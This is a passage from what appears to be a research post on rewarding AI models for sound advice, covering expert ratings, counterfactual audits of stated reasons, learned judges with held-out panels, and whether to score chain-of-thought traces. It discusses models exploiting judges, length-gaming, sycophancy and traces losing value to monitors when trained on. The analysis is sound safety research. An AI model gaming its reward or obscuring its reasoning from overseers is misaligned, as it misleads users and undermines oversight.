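Removing the reasons prevents a well-written argument from raising the rating of a poor recommendation. Judge models changed their verdicts on the same answers after reading the reasoning, and in the forecasting tournament the most persuasive group was the least accurate. The wording should also be similar across models, so that experts can't recognize which model wrote a recommendation. Conditions have to stay, because "move him if the doctor finds he can't decide" is a different course of action from "move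 him".

Experts will often disagree about a family like this one. If six out of ten would choose carers and four would choose a trial stay, forcing a single right answer would throw away useful information. Each expert could instead say whether a recommendation is acceptable, and the score could be the share who say yes. Experts should also rate the recommendations for the altered messages. Otherwise a model could score well on the original message and still give poor advice when the father can't decide.

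The reward then has to combine the audit and the rating. Let $E$ be the share of experts who accept the recommendation, and let $P$ be 1 if the model passes the audit and 0 if it fails. Adding $E$ and $P$ would give too much reward to bad advice that passes the audit, as the example shows.

| Model | $E$ | $P$ | $E+P$ | $E(1+0.5P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, reasoning has no effect | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
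| Bad advice, follows its reasoning | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Good advice, follows its reasoning | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The sum ranks the second model above the first, though the daughter would be better off with the first. In the last column, passing the audit adds little unless the advice is already good. Yu and colleagues similarly rank only the traces that reach right answers. Grouped criteria also stop easy points from making up for a missed decision.

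Experts can't rate every response in a training run that produces many thousands. A developer could collect expert ratings for a smaller set, train a judge to predict them from the recommendation alone, and keep a separate panel of experts for the final test. The policy might still learn to exploit the judge, but the panel could reveal this because its ratings played no part in training.

### Which text should the reward score?

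The methods so far mostly score the reasoning trace, which comes before the answer and so can influence the recommendation. The trace can also reveal more than the final response does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well another model could detect properties such as bias or cheating in 24 environments. In almost every setting, reading the trace worked substantially better than reading only the actions and final outputs. One exception relevant to advice was a task designed to test for sycophancy, where even the traces revealed very little.

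Scoring reasoning traces during training may make them less informative to overseers. Leaving them unscored also keeps them as separate evidence of whether training worked.

Scoring the reasons shown to the user helps her more directly, because she can act on them. It also has an obvious drawback if the reward encourages length, as the medical experiments showed. If the reasons come before the recommendation, they can influence it as a trace does.

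The audit can work with these reasons alone. A final response could tell the daughter, "I suggest carers because your father can decide for himself. If the doctor finds that he can't, I would suggest a month's trial stay instead." The developer can test that statement by changing the doctor's finding and sampling new recommendations, without scoring the trace. The daughter can use the same statement to decide when to reconsider.

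This could still change the trace, so the developer would need to compare traces from before and after training. But the reward would apply to a claim the daughter can see and an experiment can disprove.
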